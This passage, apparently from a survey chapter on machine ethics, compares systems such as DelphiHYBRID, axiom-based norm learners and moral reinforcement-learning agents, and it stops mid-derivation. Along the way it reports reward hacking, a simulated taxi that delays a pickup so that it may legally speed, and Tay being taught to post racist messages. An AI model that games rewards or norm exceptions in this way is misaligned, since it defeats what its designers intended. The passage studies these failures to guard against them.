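Keeping all seven verdicts scores 11, the sum of their weights. Dropping the first, Delphi's mistaken verdict, loses 3 points but gains 4 by removing four clashes, for a total of 12, the highest possible score. Five of the remaining verdicts are "bad" and one is "good", so the answer is "bad". If there had been only two clashes, the program would have kept the mistaken verdict.

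In this example, a simple vote among all seven verdicts would also have given "bad", by five to two. Dropping verdicts changes the answer only when the vote is close. It also shows a reader which verdict conflicted with the others.

### What the rules gained and cost

To test DelphiHYBRID, Jiang and colleagues collected morally charged queries from Delphi's public website, choosing topics that were difficult for Delphi. Five people judged each one, and the majority answer counted as correct. DelphiHYBRID was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on these queries but 2.0% less accurate on ordinary cases from Commonsense Norm Bank.

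If both figures are percentage points, the rules improve overall accuracy only when more than about 35% of queries are difficult. Everyday questions rarely involve subjects like genocide, so DelphiHYBRID would probably make more mistakes in total than Delphi. It could still be the better system if the errors it prevents are much more serious than the ones it adds, but an accuracy score counts all errors equally. The test cases also favour the hybrid because they are questions Delphi tends to get wrong, so almost any sensible change to its answers will correct some.

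The experiment leaves open whether the rules reduce prejudice, since Jiang and colleagues report the human-rights test only for Delphi and Delphi+.

Jiang and colleagues chose Gert's principles as a demonstration, not because they endorse his theory, and other designers could substitute a different list. DelphiHYBRID has no general ranking of principles, so when two conflict, as "do not kill" and "save life" do in the bear case, the outcome depends on word counts and votes. Jiang and colleagues also implemented each principle in several ways, for example once for the whole event and once for its parts, and each version produces its own verdict. A principle with four versions can therefore count as four votes, so an engineering decision about how to detect killing also affects how much weight killing gets.

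The rules miss some errors. They react only to what COMET infers, so a harmful act described in bland language might trigger none of them. Gert's principles are also unlikely to catch mistakes about local custom. Delphi calls eating with the left hand in India "normal", although many people there consider it unclean, and a rule against killing or causing pain would not correct that. COMET, GPT-3 and Delphi also all learned from people's writing, so they may make the same mistake. In that case, their verdicts will agree and the program will find no clash.

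### Learning norms from what people say

Taylor Olson and Kenneth Forbus of Northwestern University built a system that learns norms from sentences. The first version, described in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022), stores each norm as a record of a behaviour, a context, an evaluation and a frequency. "You should not eat on the bus" supplies an evaluation, while "People never eat on the bus" supplies only a frequency. Keeping the two separate matters because some common behaviour, such as cheating, is wrong.

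People often disagree about norms, so the system combines their statements using Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence that can leave some belief unassigned when the evidence is weak or ambiguous. For example, if a child sees a customer throw peanut shells on a restaurant floor and nobody objects, the child learns that throwing them there is either obligatory or optional. The theory can assign belief to "obligatory or optional" as a whole, without dividing it between the two.

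Suppose one speaker says that smoking in the house is forbidden, and another says that it is optional. In Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, each statement has a reliability of 0.9, so the system assigns 0.9 to the speaker's answer and leaves 0.1 unassigned. To combine the two statements (the example is invented), it multiplies the figures:

- Both speakers are reliable: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This is impossible, because their answers contradict each other.
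- Only the first is reliable: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for "forbidden".
- Only the second is reliable: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for "optional".
- Neither is reliable: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which stays unassigned.

Dempster's rule discards the impossible case and divides the other figures by their sum, 0.19. This gives about 0.47 for "forbidden", 0.47 for "optional" and 0.05 unassigned. The *belief* in "forbidden" is the evidence directly for it, 0.47. Its *plausibility* is all the evidence that does not contradict it, including the unassigned part, which comes to about 0.53. The system accepts a norm when the average of belief and plausibility is at least 0.9. Here the average is 0.5, so it accepts neither answer. If a third speaker also says "forbidden", belief rises to 0.91 and plausibility to 0.92, so the system accepts that smoking is forbidden.

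With these settings, a two-to-one majority is enough, and so is a single statement that nobody contradicts. That may be reasonable for rules about smoking or shoes, but it makes the system easy to corrupt. Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay within a day because Twitter users had taught it to post racist and misogynistic messages.

### Axioms that testimony cannot overturn

To prevent this, Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, gave the system moral rules that do not depend on testimony. Four prohibit harming an agent, restricting freedom, acting unfairly and blocking access to resources, and one requires helping others. Olson's later account of the system adds prohibitions on lying and breaking agreements.

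The system applies an axiom by reasoning from general kinds of action to specific ones. If someone asks about kicking a dog, it sets up an imaginary case in which an agent kicks a dog and tries to prove that the case involves harming an agent. The proof succeeds because the system's knowledge base contains the facts that a dog is a kind of agent and that kicking an agent is a kind of harm. The system therefore concludes that kicking a dog is forbidden. Olson and Forbus call this conclusion knowledge, as opposed to belief from testimony. The system adopts a belief only if it has no knowledge about the same action, so it will condemn kicking dogs no matter how many people say it is good.

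Olson defends this priority with the story of Gullible Joe, who believes his friends when they tell him as a joke that the moon is made of cheese. Even if they turned out to be right, Joe would only have been lucky, because he would have believed them whether or not it was true. A scientist could check the claim about the moon with instruments, but no instrument can check whether hitting people is wrong. Olson therefore argues that a learner must test moral testimony against more basic moral rules.

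The conclusions still depend on facts, so they can change with circumstances. For example, Olson derives that drunk driving is wrong from the axiom against harm and the fact that drunk driving harms people. The derivation would fail in a video game, where nobody gets hurt. But drunk driving only makes harm likely, and the system treats the harm as certain. Sober driving also harms people occasionally, and the logic cannot express how much risk is too much.

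### A test from research on moral development

Psychologists who study moral development distinguish moral rules from conventions. They describe an action, such as a child hitting a brother or a boy entering the girls' bathroom, and ask people whether it is all right and whether it would be if an authority allowed it. People tend to change their answer for conventions but still say that hitting is wrong.

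Olson and Forbus turned this questionnaire into a test for their system. From earlier studies they took 109 different actions, 34 moral and 75 conventional, and reversed the verdict on each. In this "Inverted World", everyone teaches that people should hit each other and should eat with their fingers. A good learner would reject the first lesson and adopt the second. The table shows how often the system did so, with and without the axioms:

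| Type of rule | Without axioms | With axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral prohibitions | 0 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| Moral obligations | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Conventions | 75 of 75 | 74 of 75 |

The axioms blocked every false lesson about prohibitions and stopped the system from adopting only one convention, talking back to a teacher, which the knowledge base connected with harm. The system gave the expected reason for 26 of its 28 correct moral answers. In one of the other two, it rejected coercing someone with a gun because of harm rather than loss of freedom, which is also a reasonable objection.

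The system's perfect score on prohibitions is partly a result of its preparation. Olson added 120 facts and 20 rules to the knowledge base, including a rule that banishing people because they are disabled is discrimination. Where the psychological studies disagreed about whether a rule was moral or conventional, Olson and Forbus chose the label that fit the axioms. The result shows that axioms can protect a system against false testimony when the necessary facts are available, but it is weak evidence that they could do so in situations the designers had not prepared for.

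It also shows that the method does not work well for duties to help. If harming is forbidden and kicking a dog is a way of harming, then kicking a dog is forbidden. But if helping is obligatory and giving blood is a way of helping, it does not follow that giving blood is obligatory, because a person could help in some other way. The system therefore could not reject the lesson that people should not help an injured person. A care robot with these axioms would refuse to steal a resident's insulin, but the axioms might not require it to fetch insulin for a resident who needs it. Olson proposes more specific obligations, such as helping anyone who is unconscious, or reasoning about the harm that would follow if nobody helped.

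### Who writes the axioms, and what happens when they conflict

Olson and Forbus wrote the axioms, drawing on research into moral development. Olson considers the objection that this gives the programmers' testimony a higher status than everyone else's, and replies that a few very abstract rules are less likely to reflect one society's outlook than thousands of specific verdicts. Programmers should also write the rules behind what Rawls called a veil of ignorance, as if they did not know their own place in society. Olson admits that this only deflects the objection. Moreover, the more abstract an axiom is, the more it depends on facts that connect it to particular actions. If the system also learned those facts from people, someone could get around the axiom against harm without mentioning morality, by teaching the system that dogs are not agents.

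Axioms can conflict. A surgeon has to cut a patient to cure them, and cutting is a kind of harm, so the system can infer both that harming the patient is obligatory and that it is forbidden. Olson and Forbus regard such contradictions as useful because they reveal moral dilemmas. They suggest comparing degrees of harm in urgent cases and, in the long run, removing the dilemma, as anaesthetics removed the pain of surgery.

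But their system does neither, so it can detect a dilemma but, unlike the Andersons' program, cannot settle it. Olson also acknowledges that the axiom against harm is too strict, since under it, life-saving surgery on a willing patient would be wrong. Olson suggests that perhaps the system should only identify reasons for and against an action and leave the final judgement to a person.

### Letting data settle only the facts

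Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, separate moral principles from learning more strictly. They object to learning any ethical norms from people's judgements, even within limits set by rules, because what people approve of does not show what is right. They would not use ethicists' judgements either, and cite evidence that professional ethicists are as prone to bias as everyone else. In their scheme, ethical principles set the conditions under which an action is right, and a learned model helps find out whether those conditions hold.

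The scheme starts with an action plan, which consists of an action and the agent's reasons for it. For a self-driving vehicle, the agent is the designer of the software. A principle turns each plan into a *test proposition*, a statement that must be true if the plan is ethical. The generalisation principle, which comes from Immanuel Kant, requires that the agent's reasons would still make sense if everyone with the same reasons did the same thing. In modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, the test proposition is:

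◇ₐ*P*(∀*x*(*C*(*x*) ⇒ₓ *A*(*x*)) ∧ *C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*))

*C*(*a*) means that the reasons apply to agent *a*, and *A*(*a*) means that *a* performs the action. The part beginning with ∀*x* means that everyone to whom the reasons apply treats them as justifying the action. *P* means that it is physically possible for all of this to be true together, and ◇ₐ means that *a* can rationally believe that it is possible.

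Suppose an ambulance uses its siren and lights whenever they would save time, even when there is no emergency. The reason *C* is that the siren would save time, and the action *A* is using it. The test proposition is that the siren could still save time if all ambulances used theirs on every trip. If surveys or a traffic model showed that most drivers would then start to ignore sirens, the proposition would be false and the plan unethical. A plan to use the siren only in emergencies would presumably pass, since drivers make way for ambulances now.

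Popular opinion can matter in this scheme, but only as factual evidence. In some countries, drivers pull into a stream of traffic without waiting for a gap, and others expect this and make room. Where people consider it unacceptable, other drivers don't expect it, and it causes accidents. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson would therefore have a car find out what local drivers consider acceptable. If they consider pulling out without a gap unacceptable, the car should wait because pulling out would be dangerous, and their opinion is evidence of that danger.

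### Three principles and their order

The other two principles concern utility and autonomy. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson chose all three because philosophers have studied them closely, but they do not defend the principles in the paper or claim that the list is complete. They require each plan to pass the tests for generalisation and autonomy first, and the agent then compares the expected utility of the plans that remain.

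The autonomy principle forbids plans that are incompatible with another person's ethical plans, unless that person has given informed consent. It permits some uses of force. For example, if a pedestrian intends to cross only when no cars are coming, pulling them out of the path of a car they haven't noticed is compatible with that plan. In GenEth's driving cases, by contrast, taking control from a driver counts as a violation of autonomy whatever the driver intended.

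In one of the paper's examples, which resembles those cases, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another vehicle follows close behind. If the car does not brake, it will hit the pedestrian, which is incompatible with whatever the pedestrian planned to do. If it brakes, the vehicle behind might still stop in time, however unlikely that is. Only braking passes the autonomy test, so the car should brake, and there is no need to compare the utility of the two plans.

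The answer seems right, but the reasoning depends on the difference between a very likely injury and a certain one. If the car could predict with certainty that the vehicle behind would crash and injure its driver, both plans would fail the test, unless one of the people involved had consented to the risk. So although the scheme never has to weigh its principles against each other, together they can rule out every option and leave it without an answer. It could not then fall back on utility, because utility only compares plans that have passed the other tests.

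A plan can also pass because of its wording. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson give the example of a person who steals a watch from a shop because they want it and can get away with it. This plan fails, since shops would install better security if everyone did the same. But if the plan applied only to people with the thief's exact name and birthday, shops would have no reason to react and it would pass. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson block this by requiring the plan to state the most general reasons that the agent takes to justify the action. A person may know their real reasons, but a robot has only those its programmers wrote down, and the test proposition cannot show whether they are general enough.

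Kim, Hooker and Donaldson did not build or test a system. They use the notation of modal logic to make the principles precise, but do not define rules of deduction, so a computer could not yet work out from the formulas what an agent can "rationally believe". They expect a program could generate most test propositions fairly easily, though those for utility would be harder. Learned models would then have to predict how people would behave if everyone adopted a plan, which is difficult because nobody has observed a world in which every ambulance always uses its siren.

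## How can a robot that learns by reward also learn moral rules?

The hybrid systems described so far mostly return verdicts, but a robot has to choose one movement after another while it does a job. Engineers often train robots to do this by reinforcement learning. A real or simulated robot, called the agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, its reward. Over many trials it learns a policy, which picks an action in each situation to collect as much reward as possible. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 that arrives six steps later is worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53.

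Researchers most often add morality by putting it in the reward. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024), a review of work published before January 2024, lists 22 papers that change the reward function and eight that change the policy.

### Why a single reward fits duties badly

A single reward puts the robot's task and every moral consideration on one scale. In the Saarland University master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) argues that this commits the designer to consequentialism, the view that only consequences make actions right or wrong. Philosophers dispute whether every ethical theory can be restated in consequentialist terms.

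The thesis uses the example of a robot that must carry a package across a narrow bridge. People may be standing on the bridge, and others may fall into the water and drown unless the robot pulls them out. Suppose a delivery and a rescue each earn a reward of 1. The robot is about to deliver the package, which ends the training run, when someone falls in. If it turns back, it will complete the rescue six steps later and the delivery twelve steps later. These are worth 0.53 and 0.28, a total of 0.81, while delivering now is worth 1. The robot therefore learns to deliver the package and let the person drown. (The distances are invented.)

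A designer could prevent this by making a rescue worth more than 1.35. Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues developed a method for calculating the smallest moral weight for which the best policy always puts morality first. When Dargasz applied it to a simulated bridge, the weight was 0.53 if the robot always began at its usual starting point, but 3.56 if it could begin anywhere. The higher figure came from a position like the one above, with the robot about to finish its delivery. The weight therefore depends on the map's layout as well as on what matters morally.

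If a task's reward has no upper limit, no fixed penalty can reliably stop a robot from breaking a rule, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, makes this point and also rejects multiplying the reward by zero after a violation. The robot would then lose no more reward for two violations than for one, and if it expected a negative reward, it could raise that to zero by breaking a rule.

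Duties can also outweigh each other, but no number of delivered parcels outweighs a duty not to injure people. Designers can still base rewards on rules, and Vishwanath and colleagues classify systems built this way as deontological, meaning based on duties. But an agent trained this way still treats breaking a rule as a loss of reward that it can make up elsewhere.

### An agent that acts on reasons

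Dargasz built an agent that uses rewards to learn how to carry out its duties, but not to decide which duty comes first. The design follows a proposal by Kevin Baum and colleagues, and its logic comes from the philosopher John Horty. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It receives a list of morally relevant facts, such as "someone is on the bridge" or "someone is in the water".
2. It applies default rules to derive obligations from these facts. If someone is on the bridge, it must not push them off. If someone is in the water, it must rescue them.
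3. It checks whether the obligations conflict. The first is a constraint, which allows any action that a trained network considers safe. The second is a goal, which allows only the action chosen by another network, trained to perform rescues. The obligations conflict if no action satisfies both.
4. If they conflict, the rule with higher priority wins. If the agent has not learned a priority, it chooses at random, so that it does not simply freeze.
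5. It acts. If it has a moral goal, the rescue network takes control. If it has only constraints, it continues its delivery, but a filter called a shield blocks unsafe actions.
6. It may receive a correction from a moral judge, which can be a person or a program. The judge names the duty that the agent neglected and the fact that gave rise to it. The agent adds this rule if it is new, and ranks it above the rules it has just acted on.

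Suppose the agent is on the north shore, directly above a person on the bridge, and someone is drowning near the south shore. The rescue network selects a move down, which could knock the person off the bridge, so the two duties conflict. The agent hasn't ranked them yet and happens to choose the rule against pushing. The shield blocks the move down, and the agent steps left instead. The judge replies that it should have attempted a rescue because someone was in the water. The agent now ranks rescue first and moves down the next time it faces this conflict.

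Each correction works like a labelled dilemma that includes a reason, so the agent can learn a new rule from a single case. The Andersons' training cases don't include reasons.

However, the update in step 6 can add a ranking that the judge did not intend. Suppose the judge puts the rule against pushing people first, and the agent has learned only that rule. One person is on the bridge and another is in the water, but the agent is far from both, so the duties do not yet conflict. The agent continues its delivery, and the judge says that it should have started a rescue. The agent adds the rescue rule, but also ranks it above the rule against pushing, because it was following the rule against pushing at the time. In a later conflict it pushes someone, the judge objects, and the agent adds the opposite ranking without deleting the first. Each rule now defeats the other. Under the definitions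 in the thesis, neither is binding in a conflict, so the agent continues its delivery without a shield. This follows from the algorithm as written, but it is not one of Dargasz's experiments, in which the judge always put rescue first.

### What the bridge experiments showed

Dargasz tested the agent in a simulated 7 × 7 grid. One person crosses the bridge, and another walks along the south shore and falls into the water at a fixed spot. The delivery and rescue networks each trained for 3,000 episodes, and the network that predicts pushes trained on 30,000 random positions. A program with built-in rules then acted as the judge for 100 episodes. By the end, the agent had learned both rules and the intended priority.

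In 1,000 test episodes, the agent delivered every package and rescued people in all 631 episodes where someone fell in. It pushed someone off the bridge 44 times, as often as it detected a conflict, so its behaviour matched its rules.

For comparison, Dargasz trained a second agent on a single reward, using the method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. This agent also delivered every package, carried out rescues in all 874 episodes in which someone fell in, and pushed nobody. It had learned that it had time to wait for the person on the bridge to move on before starting the rescue. It had also learned where the other person would fall in, and waited there.

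Dargasz considers this overfitting, because the second agent relied on details of one simulation. This is a fair objection to waiting at the fixed spot, since real people do not always fall in at the same place. It is a weaker objection to letting the other person pass, because a careful rescuer would also consider whether there was time to avoid a second accident. The reason-based agent cannot do this, because its rules do not account for probabilities or timing.

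The agent's behaviour in a less predictable version of the simulation shows this limitation. Dargasz started every episode in the conflict described above, with a 50% chance that a collision would push the person off the bridge. When a person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent completed the rescue in 761 of 1,000 episodes and pushed someone in 456. When the chance of drowning rose to 30%, it completed the rescue in only 413 episodes but still pushed someone in 450. Dargasz argues that prioritising rescue is still reasonable if the judge does not know these probabilities, but accepts that an agent should in principle be able to consider them. Dargasz did not run this test on the second agent because the method for calculating its weight requires a predictable environment. The claim that reasons generalise better than rewards under uncertainty therefore rests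 mainly on argument.

Another experiment showed that an agent can recognise a duty without being able to fulfil it. Dargasz changed a version with two bridges so that people fell in at one of the bridges instead of at the shore. The reason-based agent still recognised its duty, but its rescue network often went to the old spot, and it earned the rescue reward only 99 times although someone fell in during 396 episodes. Retraining that network alone solved the problem. The agent with a single reward also failed after a similar change, and needed both a new weight and complete retraining.

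Even when the agent has the right rule, corrections from the judge cannot fix a faulty skill for following it, because the networks learn skills from rewards that Dargasz wrote separately. For example, the judge expected the agent to stay off an occupied bridge, but the network had learned only not to push anyone, so the agent still walked onto the bridge behind people. The judge also expected the agent to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but it went to the nearest person.

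The agent also puts every duty before its task, however little is at stake. In one test, a person was stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. The agent could have delivered its package on the way to them by taking a slightly longer route, but it took the shortest one. Dargasz suggests adding practical reasons to the same ranking, so that people could teach the agent when a small delay is acceptable.

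### Judges that produce the reward

Chaput's thesis chapter *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives* describes a system that keeps moral values in the reward but makes it easier for people to see where the reward comes from. Ethicists and other experts may find it hard to express their expectations as a mathematical function. A badly written function can lead to reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing what its designer wanted. For example, an agent might circle a goal forever because approaching it earns points.

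Chaput replaced the reward function with a group of programs called judges. Each judge assesses the agent's behaviour against one moral value, and their assessments together form the reward. Chaput tried two kinds of judge. LAJIMA uses explicit logical rules, and AJAR uses a graph of arguments that can defeat one another.

Alcaraz, who helped develop AJAR, gives an example of a judge concerned with environmental sustainability. "Low gas emissions" counts in an agent's favour and "high gas emissions" counts against it, but "not often activated" can defeat the second argument. The judge removes the defeated arguments and can calculate the reward as the share of the remaining arguments that are favourable. If three are favourable and one is unfavourable, the reward is 0.75. If another argument defeats the unfavourable one, the reward rises to 1. This makes the reward easier to repair, because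 a designer who notices reward hacking can add an argument that defeats the one the agent is exploiting.

Chaput tested the system on a simulated smart grid, an electricity network in which each learning agent chooses amounts of energy for a user with particular needs. The values included users' well-being and an equal distribution of comfort. To protect privacy, agents could not see each other's data. This made learning harder, because the other agents' behaviour looked like random noise. Chaput therefore rewarded each agent for its own contribution, calculated by comparing the grid's actual state with what it would have been if that agent had not acted.

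With ordinary mathematical rewards, Chaput's learning algorithms did better than two established ones, including when new moral values were added during training. Results remained satisfactory with 50 agents. Agents could also learn from the symbolic judges' readable judgements, but Chaput says the results could have been better, especially with LAJIMA, and that the rules may have been too naive. The experiments don't show that agents learn better from these judgements than from a formula.

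This version still combines the judges' assessments into one number, so an agent can make up for a poor result on one value with a good result on another. A later version keeps a separate score for each value. It first discards any action if another scores higher on at least one value and no lower on the rest. It then compares each remaining action's scores with the best that action could have achieved, which gives a ratio from 0 to 1 for each value. The user sets a minimum ratio for each value, and the agent chooses an action that meets every minimum. If none does, the agent treats the situation as a dilemma and involves the user.

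In an invented example, a user requires more than 0.7 for well-being and more than 0.6 for equality. One action scores 0.9 for well-being and 0.4 for equality, and another scores 0.6 and 0.8. Neither meets both requirements, so this is a dilemma for that user. Someone who required only 0.5 for well-being would have no dilemma, because the second action would be acceptable. The agent is fully autonomous if the minimums are very low, and refers almost every decision to the user if they are very high.

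When a dilemma arises, the user chooses an action and defines its context by setting a range for each measurement the agent takes. The agent repeats that choice in any later dilemma whose measurements fall within those ranges. Users do not have to say how many units of equality are worth one unit of well-being, which most people would find difficult. But a context can include only what the agent measures. If a user puts comfort first because a relative is ill, an agent with no information about illness will continue to put comfort first after the relative recovers.

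Chaput chose the values and wrote the rules, but says that a wider group, including users and moral philosophers, should make such choices. Field experiments would also be needed to find out whether people agree with the agents' decisions.

### Counting violations separately

Alcaraz uses AJAR in a system called π-NoCCHIO, where a good result on the task cannot make up for a broken norm. The agent learns to estimate how much task reward each action will bring and how many norm violations it will lead to. It keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then chooses the one with the highest expected reward.

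Suppose an autonomous taxi has to pick up a customer in a city with a speed limit of 50 km/h. Stopping on the road has an expected reward of 100 but breaks a parking rule. Driving on to a nearby parking space at 70 km/h has an expected reward of 80 but breaks the speed limit. Driving there at 50 km/h has a reward of 60, and at 30 km/h a reward of 40, and neither breaks a rule. The taxi discards the first two options because they break rules and drives to the space at 50 km/h, and it would do the same even if the reward for stopping on the road were a million.

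Programs representing the taxi company and the police exchange arguments to decide whether a norm applies. For example, the company's program argues that taxis are exempt from the norm against stopping on the road, but this exemption does not apply if the taxi is off duty or a parking space is nearby. If the norm still applies after these arguments and the taxi has not complied, the taxi receives a violation. The programs are needed only during training, so the company can remove its private information before the taxi goes into service. Investigators could reconnect the programs after an accident to see which norms had applied.

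In a simulated city of 10 × 10 squares, the taxi trained for two million steps, which took about ten minutes. It learned to deliver its passenger without breaking any norms and earned 77 of a possible 79 points. In a variant, Alcaraz sometimes forced the speed limit to apply even when an exception would have lifted it, and the taxi learned to obey these instructions too.

Always minimising violations first can be too strict, because even a tiny risk of a violation rules out an otherwise much better action. Alcaraz also tested a version with a margin of tolerance. With a tolerance of one violation, the taxi took a short cut across the pavement and earned more reward. The margin lets the taxi trade some compliance with norms for better performance on its task, up to a limit set by the designer.

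Writing all the arguments by hand takes a lot of work, so Alcaraz also developed ARIA, an algorithm that learns exceptions to a norm from data about behaviour. A person or another program must first supply the norm. ARIA then searches for circumstances in which the norm does not apply, and for circumstances that cancel those exceptions, and outputs them as a graph that π-NoCCHIO can use. Alcaraz compared ARIA's accuracy on standard datasets with that of a support vector machine.

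However, behaviour is ambiguous evidence of norms. Alcaraz criticises an earlier method by Matthias Scheutz and colleagues, which learns obligations from what people do, because it cannot distinguish obligations from conveniences. People pay for what they take from a shop, and they also take the lift to the tenth floor, but only the first is a duty. Supplying the norm in advance avoids that mistake, but it does not settle whether drivers who speed on an empty road are using an accepted exception or breaking the rule.

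### Norm avoidance

An agent that learns to minimise violations may also learn to prevent a norm from applying. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and observed it in the simulated taxi. The taxi was allowed to speed in the evening with a passenger on board, because the passenger was then late. In one version of the simulation, waiting carried no penalty until the passenger was on board, so the taxi learned to delay the pickup until evening so that it could speed. The exception was not meant for taxis that make themselves late, but the taxi earned the highest possible reward, and counting violations could not reveal the problem because there were none.

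Writing norms more carefully is one response, but Alcaraz considers it unrealistic because computer scientists have often overlooked flaws in their designs, such as numbers that outgrow the memory set aside for them.

Forbidding all avoidance of norms would not work either, because some avoidance is desirable. In another of Dargasz's experiments, the robot could choose between two bridges, and a person permanently blocked one of them. Trained with the shield, the robot learned to use the free bridge, where the rule against pushing did not restrict it. Avoiding the rule in this way served the rule's purpose, because it put nobody in danger.

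A remedy therefore has to prevent the taxi's trick without preventing the robot's detour. Alcaraz formally defines norm avoidance, proposes several ways to reduce it in reinforcement learning, and compares them in a set of small artificial environments. The environments differ in whether the agent or something outside its control creates the exception, whether the agent can reach its goal while fully complying with the norm, and whether it has a second goal that would bring about the exception anyway. These differences matter because an agent that benefits from an exception by chance, or while pursuing another legitimate goal, has not necessarily exploited it. The taxi created its own exception, and it could have delivered the passenger on time within the speed limit. Alcaraz describes the solution as specific to reinforcement learning and only a first step.

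### What people still have to supply

The three systems divide the work between learning and people in different ways.

| | Dargasz | Chaput | Alcaraz |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent learns | Moral rules and their priority, and how to carry them out | How to score well on each value, and how to repeat users' choices | How much reward and how many violations each action will bring |
| What people write by hand | The relevant facts and a reward for each skill | The values and the judges' rules or arguments | The norms and, without ARIA, the arguments about exceptions |
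| What feedback people give | The duty neglected and the reason for it | Minimum scores, and a choice of action in each new kind of dilemma | None is required, but an operator can switch some norms on or off |

Only Dargasz's agent learns moral rules from corrections, and it had to learn just two. People had already defined the values that Chaput's agents learn to satisfy and the norms that Alcaraz's taxi learns to obey. Like the Andersons' programs, all three received the relevant facts in a convenient form, whereas a real delivery robot would have to recognise from its camera that someone was drowning rather than swimming.

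The results cannot show which system is best, because each was tested in a different simulated world. Vishwanath and colleagues found the same problem throughout the field. Research teams rarely use the same test settings, and they usually compare their systems with agents that have no ethics, which is an easy standard to beat. Dargasz's comparison with a rival moral agent is an exception, and the rival did better on the first test.

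## Which of these systems have run on robots?

Of the systems described so far that learn from labelled moral cases, only the Andersons' has chosen a physical robot's actions. Dargasz, Chaput and Alcaraz tested their agents in simulated worlds, while Guarini's networks, the Moral Machine models and Delphi judged cases that people had already put into words or numbers. Other researchers have given physical robots ethical rules, but wrote the rules by hand.

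### When the Andersons' robot calls a doctor

The Andersons' Nao robot uses a learned principle to compare notifying a doctor with leaving the patient alone. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give the version that GenEth derived for medication reminders. Notifying is preferable if at least one of these conditions holds:

- It is better for preventing harm by at least 1.
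- It is better for the patient's benefit by at least 3.
- It is worse by no more than 1 for preventing harm, 3 for benefit and 1 for autonomy.

Suppose a patient puts off a medicine that brings comfort but prevents no harm (the scores here are invented). At first, notifying the doctor scores 1 for benefit and −1 for autonomy, and not notifying scores −1 and 1. The differences are 2 and −2, which meet none of the conditions, so the robot leaves the patient alone. Later, more benefit is at stake and the benefit scores become 2 and −2. The benefit difference is now 4, so the robot notifies the doctor.

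The Andersons later gave the robot more to do. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, list six possible actions: charging its battery, reminding the patient about medicine, engaging a patient who has not moved for some time, warning that it will notify an overseer, notifying the overseer, and returning to a position where it waits for tasks. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, explain how it chooses among them:

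1. Software combines sensor readings with information entered in advance and reduces them to ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "battery low", "time for medication" and "refused medication".
2. A decision tree converts the perceptions into a score for each action on each of seven duties, or 42 numbers in all. A program learned this tree from examples that the project's ethicist supplied.
3. A learned principle with ten clauses compares the actions in pairs and sorts them.
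4. The robot carries out the action at the top of the list.

In the 2017 example, reminding scores 1 for honouring commitments and every other action scores −1, so the robot reminds the patient. Liao and colleagues describe a later moment, when the robot has given the reminder and the patient has refused. The table lists the actions in the order the principle ranks them. It omits two duties, concerning interaction and immobility, on which every action scores 0.

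| Action | Honouring commitments | Staying ready | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Wait for tasks | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Warning ranks above notifying because it interferes less with the patient's autonomy and the two are otherwise equal. Notifying ranks above waiting because of a clause about harm. Under this clause, an action ranks higher if it is at least 1 better for preventing harm, at most 1 worse for commitments, at most 2 worse for doing good, and no worse for preventing immobility.

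This clause sets no limit on the loss of autonomy, and the perceptions do not compensate for that because they include the patient's refusal but not the reason for it or the purpose of the medicine. Refusing a mild painkiller and refusing a heart drug would therefore get the same scores, although the 2010 robot could use a doctor's estimates to tell them apart. Much of the moral judgment is also built into the decision tree, which determines how far a warning violates autonomy before the principle compares anything.

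### What the Andersons demonstrated

Anderson and Anderson describe their Nao implementation as a prototype, although Keats wrote in *Designing a Moral Machine* that they had deployed their robot in 2010, which suggests routine use. They also imagine a near-future robot called ETHEL, which makes rounds in a care home, fetches a book and alerts a nurse when a resident is in distress.

*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports that the elder-care system has run on both a simulated and a real robot. This shows that a principle learned from cases can control a machine in real time, but it is weaker evidence that the robot would treat patients well. The Ethical Turing Test used written questions, so it could not reveal errors in perception. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that perceptions are often unreliable, and propose a further layer of reasoning to detect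 contradictions between them. That layer could miss a misheard "yes", which may not contradict anything else the robot has perceived.

### A robot arm governed by sentences

A system from March 2026 replaces the ethicist's scores with a language model. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, designed it to stop a robot arm before it carries out an unethical task. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on the commonsense part of the ETHICS dataset. The model reads a description of a task and estimates the probability *p* that it is "unsafe". The governor then calculates a risk score:

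Risk = 0.6*p* + 0.2*U* + 0.2*V*

*U* is uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the probability of the more likely class, and *V* is the variance of the class probabilities. If the risk reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of doing the task.

The last two terms are meant to account for the model's doubts, but they largely offset each other. There are only two classes, with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*. If *m* is the smaller of the two, then *U* = *m*. The average of the two probabilities is ½, and each differs from it by ½ − *m*, so *V* = (½ − *m*)². Adding them gives:

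*U* + *V* = *m* + (¼ − *m* + *m*²) = ¼ + *m*²

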